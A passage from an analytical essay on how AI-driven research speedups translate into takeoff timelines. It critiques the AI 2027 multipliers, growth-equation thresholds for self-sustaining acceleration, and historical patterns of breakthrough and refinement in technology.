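Inputs other than experiment compute can also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also considers shortages of human labour, data, compute for the main training run, and compute to run the AI researchers themselves. A shortage of human labour matters as long as AI can do only part of the research.

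### Amdahl's law and the tasks left over

Computer designers have long known that speeding up part of a process brings limited gains. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/k].

If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so the speedup is about 3.6. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the speedup would be only 5.

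Making AI another ten times faster at the tasks it already does raises the speedup from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending its original tenfold speed to half of the remaining tasks instead raises the speedup to 5.3, and also raises the ceiling from 5 to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model of research around this distinction. In the model, better technology increases the research each unit of compute supplies and shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do.

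When Kokotajlo and Lifland published their multipliers of 5 to 2,000, they had already heard a version of this objection, in which a task that takes 10% of researchers' time and can't be automated limits the speedup to a factor of 10. They replied that the share of time a task takes doesn't limit progress, because AI can improve what researchers do as well as how fast they do it. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Research can still go more than twice as fast if AI picks experiments that are three times as informative.

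The software engineer Steve Newman was not persuaded by the reply, which treats progress as the product of the number of experiments and their quality. He argued that AI research involves many dissimilar activities, and that improving one often can't make up for slowness in another. If AI gave little help with 10 activities out of 200, and those 10 made up 1% of the workload, the speedup could not exceed a factor of 100. Engineers who optimise complex systems often hit this kind of limit at factors as small as 2. Newman also expected AI to develop good judgement about experiments well after coding skill, too late to help with the early multipliers.

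The dispute narrowed once Newman and the forecast's defenders compared definitions. A superhuman AI researcher by definition does the whole job, so no slow human tasks remain. Amdahl's law in its usual form then doesn't apply, and any limit has to come from compute or from waiting for experiments. Newman accepted this and redirected his doubts to the time needed to build such a system and to the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, which by definition automates only part of the work. Those doubts seem well placed, because the objection is strongest against that multiplier and for the years before full automation, which are also the only years for which there is any evidence.

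### Where AI still fails

OpenAI's November 2026 figures show how unevenly its research is automated. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

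To see how such a spread affects progress, suppose an engineer divides her time equally between monitoring training runs and writing code to run models. She hands everything to agents and redoes whatever they fail at herself. Ignoring the time she spends checking, she still has to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding, or 48% of her original work. Her speedup is 2.1, and she spends more than three quarters of her remaining time on coding. If agents then became perfect at monitoring, her speedup would rise only to 2.7.

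Real bottlenecks are harder to identify from the success rates, which cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that those choices changed over the year. An agent that can't complete a task on its own may still save a person hours of work, while work that appears successful may contain mistakes that take hours to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still have trouble with experiment planning and research judgement. According to iXBT, people also supplied most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some pretraining specialists said they had developed ideas with an agent.

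According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI said in September that tasks that resist automation could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that compute could matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers were already running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, partly because they had more compute.

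### How *AI 2027* arrived at 5 and 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland made their estimates before any of these figures existed. For the superhuman coder, they assumed that writing code would become about 100 times faster and so take almost no time. They then considered how a company could use this to speed up research on the same chips, and guessed a range for each effect.

| Effect of nearly free coding | Estimated factor |
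|---|---|
| The most important team can use all the company's chips for a while, because it no longer leaves them idle while it writes code | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams redesign projects to need smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Agents find bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more variables and rules out more errors | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

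Multiplying these ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5, partly because the same approach gave an implausible answer for the next milestone.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried three methods. In the first, they multiplied a starting value of 5 by seven more factors, including a factor of 2 to 8 for the better judgement from having many more researchers think about each decision. The result was 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

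For the second method, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined every human researcher working 30 times as fast. Each would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, which they estimated would cut the value of each hour to 22%, leaving a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. They then multiplied by a penalty for lack of diversity, which ranged from about a quarter to almost 1, and got a total of 26.

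The 22% is based on very little evidence. In an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the compute. The forecasters lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies uses more compute, then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute. Their speedup of 7 is close to the 6.5 that Greenblatt's formula gives for a thirtyfold labour acceleration, but both figures rest on guesses. The poll is also weak evidence that compute and labour are complements, because the researchers estimated that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times faster, a much smaller effect than the loss from having a tenth as much.

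The factor of 2.5 comes from the same survey as the two highest multipliers. In that survey, eight friends of the forecasters compared a company of only its best people with one of only median people. Their median answer was 6.25 when they counted all skills instead of research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company's mix of staff lies halfway between those two companies on a logarithmic scale, so the factor is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

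The third method uses interviews that another team conducted with five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewers asked how much faster AI would progress if each person at the company had 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, with a typical value of 5. Doubling this value to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplying by 2.5 for talent, gives about 24.

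Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised by how close the two estimates, 26 and 24, were, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and an error in that factor would shift both in the same direction. The 90% intervals are also wide, at 8 to 139 and 5 to 112, and the lower end of the second is no higher than the multiplier for the superhuman coder.

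The interviews also cast doubt on how the forecasters obtained that earlier multiplier. The interviewers asked the same five people about separate effects, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. The product of their answers was typically 14, almost three times what they said when asked about the total. Such effects overlap, because a team that has already shrunk its experiments, for example, gains less from stopping the bad ones early. The figure of 5 for the superhuman coder is also a product of such factors. If they overlap to the same degree, 5.8 should be closer to 2.

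### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to derive researchers' labour acceleration from this figure by asking how much more research the extra code implied. He presented his answer as a personal opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

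He applied a production function to a single researcher, with code and all her other work as the two inputs. If β is the fraction of her time that coding took before AI, and AI multiplies her code output by M without helping with anything else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives an uplift of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

When code output has risen eightfold, the uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding much faster to produce the same output, which frees a great deal of time. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, coding is 23 times faster and takes up 17% of researchers' time, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup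 explains the same output. At an elasticity of 2, coding is 4.8 times faster and takes up 83% of their time, and the uplift is 2.91. The effects of the speedup and the time share nearly cancel when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise here.

Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero, which means that researchers need code in a fixed proportion to their other work. If the other half of the job went no faster, they could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise is incompatible with this, provided that the extra code is real research code.

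That proviso is the weak point, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Researchers may also build tools they barely need, or write code because it has become fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that wordier and low-value code could reduce the real increase to about 2.5-fold, and the square root of 2.5 is only 1.6. Kwa adjusted for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than critical code and got 2.3 to 2.7. A further correction for wordiness lowers this to 1.8 to 2.1.

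The share of time that researchers used to spend on coding matters more than the elasticity. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. The basic formula gives 1.9 at 30%, 2.83 at 50% and 4.3 at 70%. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or analysis, which is surely too pessimistic. His central estimate is about 2.5.

By Greenblatt's formula, a labour acceleration of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.65 times faster and overall progress about 1.45 times faster. Kwa's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's progress. He warns against taking comfort from this, because compute is growing too. If a company's compute grew eightfold over two years while its labour acceleration reached 3.5, its research would run 5.1 times faster than before.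 The multiplier would account for only a factor of 2, and the additional chips for the rest.

### Whether AI chooses better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer to Amdahl's law depends on AI becoming better than people at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) was the first published direct test of this. It defines experimental taste as compute efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the same result as an expert with half the experiment time has twice the taste. Doubling taste is then equivalent to doubling experiment compute, so it loosens the constraint that a CES function with complements imposes.

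The test separates judgement from coding. The model under test reads a research problem and describes an experiment. A second AI, the same for every model and human tested, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The cycle repeats until the participant has used 40 hours on a single H100, a type of AI chip. The eight unpublished tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and making models resistant to malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budgets as the models, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

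Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it needed less than half as much compute as the experts. The best available model's multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If AI with this advantage chose all of a company's experiments, it would multiply software progress by 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, according to Greenblatt's formula, before counting any saving in labour.

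Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration when they compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly each participant reached them. On that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the recent surge came more from reaching good results with less compute than from reaching better ones.

Models also seem to succeed by competently combining existing ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts did not invent anything on these tasks either, but they were clearly better at checking whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements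 smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

The tasks are easier to learn from than most research at an AI company. Each has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, and none requires the participant to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the human experts could see their scores. Opus 5.0 did better when Jaffe and Sherburn made it think for longer before each experiment. A company could afford to let a model think for much longer, since an average run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282, against \$9,123 for a human expert.

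## How takeoff models turn the multiplier into dates

Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the length of a takeoff only if the multiplier stays constant. But the multiplier would rise as AI improved, so a model also has to specify how it changes.

### The *AI 2027* simulation

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into steps between milestones. For each step, they estimate how long humans alone would take and set a multiplier for the start and the end. They assume the multiplier rises exponentially between those two values and have a computer add up the calendar time.

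In the first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the typical human-only time is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. An exponential rise means that each further year of human-only work raises the multiplier by the same factor. Once the company has done a fraction p of the work, the multiplier is 5 × 5^p, and a task worth one human-only day takes 1 ÷ (5 × 5^p) days. Adding up all the tasks gives

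calendar time = 4/5 × (1 − 1/5) ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 years,

where ln 5, the natural logarithm of 5, is about 1.61. The table splits the result into the four human-only years.

| Human-only year | Multiplier at the start | Multiplier at the end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 60 days |
| Second | 7.5 | 11.2 | 40 days |
| Third | 11.2 | 16.7 | 27 days |
| Fourth | 16.7 | 25 | 18 days |

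The whole step takes 145 days, so research runs on average about ten times as fast as it would without AI. This average is well below 15, the midpoint between 5 and 25, because the company spends most of those days near the lower end of that range.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's published median for the step is 0.3 years. Most of the difference comes from a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the step takes no time. In the other 85% of cases, the human-only time has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. The median across all cases is then about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years, which rounds to the published figure. The same calculation gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, compared with 0.95 in the simulation.

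The simple formula also works for the later steps.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

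By this arithmetic, the company does 118 years of human-only work in about ten months. The simulation's median for the whole takeoff is a little longer, from March 2027 to April 2028, because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time.

The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, among other things, although their methods gave very wide ranges. Calendar time is inversely proportional to the multipliers, so halving the multipliers at the start and end of the first step would double its length to 0.8 years. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for that step.

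### Where linearity enters

The simulation measures the company's progress as the share of human-only time it has covered. This assumes two things about how evenly research advances.

One assumption is that AI becomes more useful at a steady rate as the work proceeds. If the multiplier instead stayed at 5 until the end and then jumped to 25, the first step would take 292 days. If it jumped to 25 at the start, the step would take 58 days. The human-only time and both multipliers are the same in the two cases, but the calendar time differs by a factor of five.

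The other assumption is that AI speeds up every part of the work equally. The simulation divides the human-only time for each task by the current multiplier, whether the task is fixing a bug or finding a missing idea. Suppose the second of the four years is a search for a new training principle, and AI only doubles the speed of this search. That year's work then takes six months instead of 40 days, and the whole step takes 288 days instead of 145.

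Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the possibility that something important is missing. They think there is a 25% chance that the company only needs new training environments no more expensive than the old ones, which would take people about two years to build. They give a 30% chance that it needs environments that use much more compute, and another 30% that it needs to solve a scientific problem, such as finding methods that learn from less data. They guess that each of these would take about five years. They argue that a scientific obstacle would take years but not decades to overcome, citing the decade or so of progress from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learned video games from very little experience.

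They then merge these cases into a single distribution and apply the same multipliers to all of them. But a superhuman coder would probably help much more with building training environments than with finding a missing scientific idea. If a scientific idea is what's missing, 5 may be too high a multiplier for the start of the step.

### Why later steps take longer

Equal gains in ability can take different amounts of time even when research moves through human-only time at a steady rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI's research labour by a fixed factor, so each further gain by that factor takes more work than the last.

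In their central case, the field has put in 10 years of effort, counted at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches a company's median researcher. It then takes 5 more years to match the best one, which raises cumulative effort from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. The jump from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large by definition. Cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over, and the additional human-only time is

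15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years,

which they round to 19.

This formula greatly magnifies uncertainty about the first jump. If that jump took 10 years instead of 5, the second would take 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. The 80% interval for the first jump runs from 1 to 25 years, which gives 2.3 to 394 years for the second. Dividing by multipliers of 25 to 250 reduces the central case to 0.3 calendar years and the 60-year case to 0.94, but the 394-year case would still take more than six years.

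### The growth equation behind most models

Economists usually don't set the multiplier by hand. They write down how research effort produces better software and how better software adds to the effort, then let the speed follow from the two. The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies to AI:

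(dA/dt)/A = c × E^λ × A^(−β).

A is software efficiency, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. E is the research effort at a given moment, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient.

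The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. To keep software growing at a constant rate, E^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort supports r doublings of efficiency. If r is 2, a company that doubles its effort every year can double its software efficiency every six months, as long as both exponents stay the same.

Under this equation, a one-off rise in effort speeds up software growth only temporarily. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that effort and software efficiency have been doubling every year. AI then permanently doubles the company's effort relative to this trend. The growth rate of efficiency doubles immediately, then falls back towards its old level as the company reaches harder problems. It is 1.33 times the old rate after one year, 1.14 times after two, and 1.07 times after three. The lasting gain is a factor of 2 in efficiency, which puts the company one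 year ahead of where it would have been.

The progress multiplier stays at 2 throughout, because without AI the company would work on the same harder problems at half the speed. But progress slows until it is barely faster than the past rate. A forecaster who permanently doubles the past growth rate because the multiplier is 2 will therefore predict far too much progress. The *AI 2027* timelines model contains this error.

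The outcome can be very different if AI supplies the effort. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If E is proportional to A, the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, so that r exceeds 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r equals 1, growth is steady, and if r is less than 1, it slows down even though AI does all the research.

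The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2 and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If the first took six months, infinitely many doublings would take 32 months in total. Real software would hit some limit first, but could improve a great deal before then. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

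Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies an r of about 4, because 0.6 doublings of cumulative effort bring a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings. Davidson's more recent estimate from data was 1.2. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is based on doublings in the value of AI's research and the second mainly on savings in compute. Both imply acceleration, but a modest error in Davidson's estimate would be enough to reverse that conclusion.

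### The dispute over early speedups

To predict when the takeoff will start, Lifland and Jurkovic use the same kind of interpolation for the years before the superhuman coder arrives. They measure the remaining work in 2024-months, start with a multiplier of about 1.1, and raise it towards the superhuman coder's value as progress accumulates. They then average the resulting speed of software progress with the speed of compute growth, which AI doesn't change.

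In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, tested the procedure by applying its formula to earlier years. Since nothing special happened in 2025, the formula should give sensible speeds for those years too. But it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3 to 30%. It also put the speed in 2022 well below 1, which would mean that the tools of that year slowed researchers down. Titotal calculated that the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be just 1.17 for the curve to pass through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025.

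The cause turned out to be a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate the multiplier's excess over 1:

1 + (start − 1) × [(end − 1)/(start − 1)]^p.

The code interpolated the multiplier itself, as start × (end/start)^p, instead of the amount by which it exceeds 1. In an example added in December 2025, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through, it should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. When run backwards, the intended formula approaches 1 but never falls below it, so titotal's test would have revealed the error before publication.

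The error mattered because most of the calendar time passes while the multiplier is close to 1. If software were the only source of progress, a 24-month stretch with multipliers from 1.1 to 8.5 would take 12.6 months by the intended formula and 9.3 by the faulty one. For the step from 5 to 25, the two formulas give nearly the same result, 0.41 and 0.40 years. Titotal's objection therefore affects the date when takeoff starts much more than its length.

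The forecasters' full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, puts the effect of this error at about nine months. The forecasters made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. After all these corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler of their two models moved from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's estimates. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

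The forecasters conceded much less about the shape of the trend. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, even before AI speeds up research. As titotal pointed out, such a curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens in 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. In their reply, the forecasters defended this general kind of growth by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential trend can reach in finite time.

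This argument makes it plausible that the trend will steepen, but it doesn't determine when or how quickly. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agree that many curves fit the past, but reply that an explicit model combined with judgement is still better than judgement alone. That seems right and is a reason to publish such a model, but it isn't a reason to trust the model's dates.

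### What the AI Futures Model changed

The AI Futures Model, which replaced both *AI 2027* forecasts in December 2025, calculates the multiplier from its causes instead of assigning a value to each milestone. In the model, AI increases the amount of coding labour and later improves research taste. The supply of experiment compute limits how much this helps, and further gains in software become harder to find.

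The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model predicts December 2031. The forecasters break down the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

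| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up progress less before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years later |
| Research also needs experiment compute | about 1 year later |
| The company's compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| New estimates, mostly of the time horizon trend | about 1 year later |

The first change is that the new model accounts for diminishing returns to software research and gives lower multipliers for the years before the superhuman coder. About half of the reduction in multipliers comes from correcting the interpolation error, and the rest comes from a more cautious view of what partly capable AI can contribute.

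Changes in small multipliers move the date a lot because the research they apply to still takes years. If five human-only years remain, they take two and a half years at an average multiplier of 2 and four years at 1.25. Late in the takeoff, the 95 human-only years before superintelligence take two months, so halving the much larger multipliers there would add only two months.

The new model also assigns a lower probability to a fast takeoff. To see whether research would accelerate by itself, the forecasters assume that AI does all of it and that only its research taste keeps improving, then compare how long successive doublings of the multiplier take. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before in the old forecast, but takes 1.2 times as long in the new one with Lifland's median inputs, so progress slows unless more compute or better coding makes up for it. Doublings still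 get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast.

The change comes mainly from a slower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based this estimate on how fast AI has passed through the human range of skill in other activities. The new model lets compute grow, so a takeoff that would stall with a fixed stock of chips can still reach superintelligence later. Lifland's simulations give a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model omits, such as the automation of chip production.

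A correction in January 2026 moved the model's date for a superhuman coder slightly later and made its takeoff slightly slower. Kokotajlo forecast full coding automation in 2030, a year later than the model did with his inputs. He trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would start, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one input.

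### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Two papers from September 2026 address that question of method. Both distinguish how fast progress is from whether it can keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues extend the growth equation to a loop in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

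- the return to research effort, which corresponds to r;
- the percentage gain in research effort from a small gain in AI capability;
- the gain in capability from a given percentage improvement in software.

In the simple case where AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the condition is again r > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must therefore increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

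Their evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they reported, the gain is about 9% a point. With Greenblatt's lower estimate of 1.55, it would be less than 3% a point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

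These are averages over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is growing stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is therefore better evidence about the whole period than about its last few months.

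Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose AI can improve only one of two parts of training that each use half the compute. By Amdahl's law, making that part ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement to it could more than double overall efficiency. During such a period of acceleration, the multiplier might be high and rising even though the company had already achieved most of the possible gain.

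Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement. If an AI system gets slightly better at research, its successor may gain more than it otherwise would have, but further research also gets harder. Burtsev defines a "recursive reproduction number", by analogy with the spread of a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

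Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. A small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if the expression is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

In Burtsev's equation, AI multiplies the pace research would otherwise have at the same level of capability by a factor that is essentially the progress multiplier. R depends on how fast the multiplier rises relative to how fast research gets harder, not on the multiplier's level. If research gets 2% harder with each step, a company whose multiplier is 10 but rises by only 1% per step can be slowing down, while a company whose multiplier is 1.2 but rises by 3% per step can be at the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. More staff and chips can make either company faster without changing R.

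Burtsev illustrates this with a simulation whose scale runs from 0, for current AI, to 1, for the limit of present methods. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback from AI, the simulation takes 24 years to reach AGI, a figure he chose to match recent expert surveys.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Is R ever above 1? | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
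|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | No | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | Briefly and only slightly | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | Yes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | Yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |

No data yet determine a, χ or σ, so none of these dates is a forecast. But the table shows that feedback can bring superintelligence sooner without being self-sustaining. In the second row, R stays below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the third, R falls back below 1 before AGI, but the earlier gains still bring superintelligence forward by 71 years.

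Burtsev also accounts for the time a company needs to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help with research. The *AI 2027* simulation omits this delay, and its multiplier rises continuously, as if each improvement helped with research on the day the company made it. If R is 1.5 and the cycle of training, testing and deployment takes six months, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, however many researchers and chips the company has. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly avoid this problem by assuming that their fictional company mostly keeps improving its existing systems without retraining them from scratch.

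A new architecture or training method can raise the limit of present methods. With a = 3, R is only about 0.75 at the level of AGI, and progress is losing momentum. If a breakthrough raised the limit from 1 to 1.5, research would become half as hard by Burtsev's measure, and R would jump to about 1.5. He therefore expects that self-sustaining acceleration could come in separate episodes, each starting when a new method creates opportunities and ending as researchers use them up.

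## Breakthroughs and gradual improvement in the history of technology

For more than sixty years, historians and economists have described research much as Burtsev does, with progress coming in episodes. If they are right, a month of work soon after a breakthrough achieves more than a month late in the episode, and forecasters can't safely add up months from different stages.

### Theories of breakthrough and refinement

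In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework that their whole field accepts. In his account, results that don't fit the framework accumulate, and on rare occasions a new framework replaces the old one. Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) extended the idea to technology, attributing continuous improvement to progress within one paradigm, a shared approach to a class of problems, and discontinuities to the arrival of a new paradigm. Dosi had no mathematical model for predicting when a new paradigm would arrive, and according to a summary by the STEPS Centre, he admitted that the parallel between science and technology may be tenuous.

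The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls a radical new idea a macroinvention and the later improvements to it microinventions. *Bottom-up or top-down*, an essay on the origins of the Industrial Revolution, stresses how much the famous inventors owed to hundreds of obscure artisans and engineers, who adapted the breakthroughs to work better and break down less. These small steps can add up to an enormous gain. According to Gomory and Schmitt, quoted in Utterback (1993), incremental improvements after the invention of the transistor raised the capacity of a memory chip from one bit to a million in 20 years, or about one doubling a year.

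How far such refinement can go seems to depend on how well people understand the original invention. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, Mokyr (1998) argues that people can use a technique without knowing why it works, but that such techniques are very limited and can't sustain progress.

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson tested the general pattern in 1986 on three American industries: cement, airlines and minicomputers. They followed each from its beginnings to 1980 and recorded the best performance available, such as the daily output of the largest cement kiln, the yearly seat-miles of the most capable airliner and the processor speed of the fastest minicomputer. In each industry, a few large jumps interrupted long runs of small improvements. In later work they described the period after a jump as an "era of ferment", in which designs compete until one becomes standard and incremental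 progress resumes. The design that made the original jump never became the standard in the industries they examined.

Ayres (1987) argues in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* that these jumps occur because research is most productive just after a breakthrough, then becomes less productive until the field runs into a barrier. Seventeenth-century scientists, for example, knew that accurate navigation required a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The solution was a spring-wound chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make until Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s. Faster thinking about clocks would not have helped much before then. Similarly, AI that speeds up thinking about algorithms may not help much if the next idea depends on chips that nobody has built.

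Ayres also thinks many breakthroughs are foreseeable, though their exact timing is not. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed documents for the telephone on the same day in 1876, which suggests that the state of telegraph technology mattered more than either man's inspiration. He argues that if innovations were independent random events, progress would have been much smoother.

### Algorithms on a fixed computer

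Cement kilns and airliners also improve because companies spend more on them and suppliers develop better materials. The effect of new ideas is easier to isolate in algorithms, because researchers can calculate how much less computation a new method needs on the same computer.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each made up of the known methods for solving one problem exactly. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. By this standard, the average family improved just 1.44 times after its first algorithm.

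Just under half of the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year, usually because a new method made a previously hopeless problem manageable. For problems with a million data points, the median family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware.

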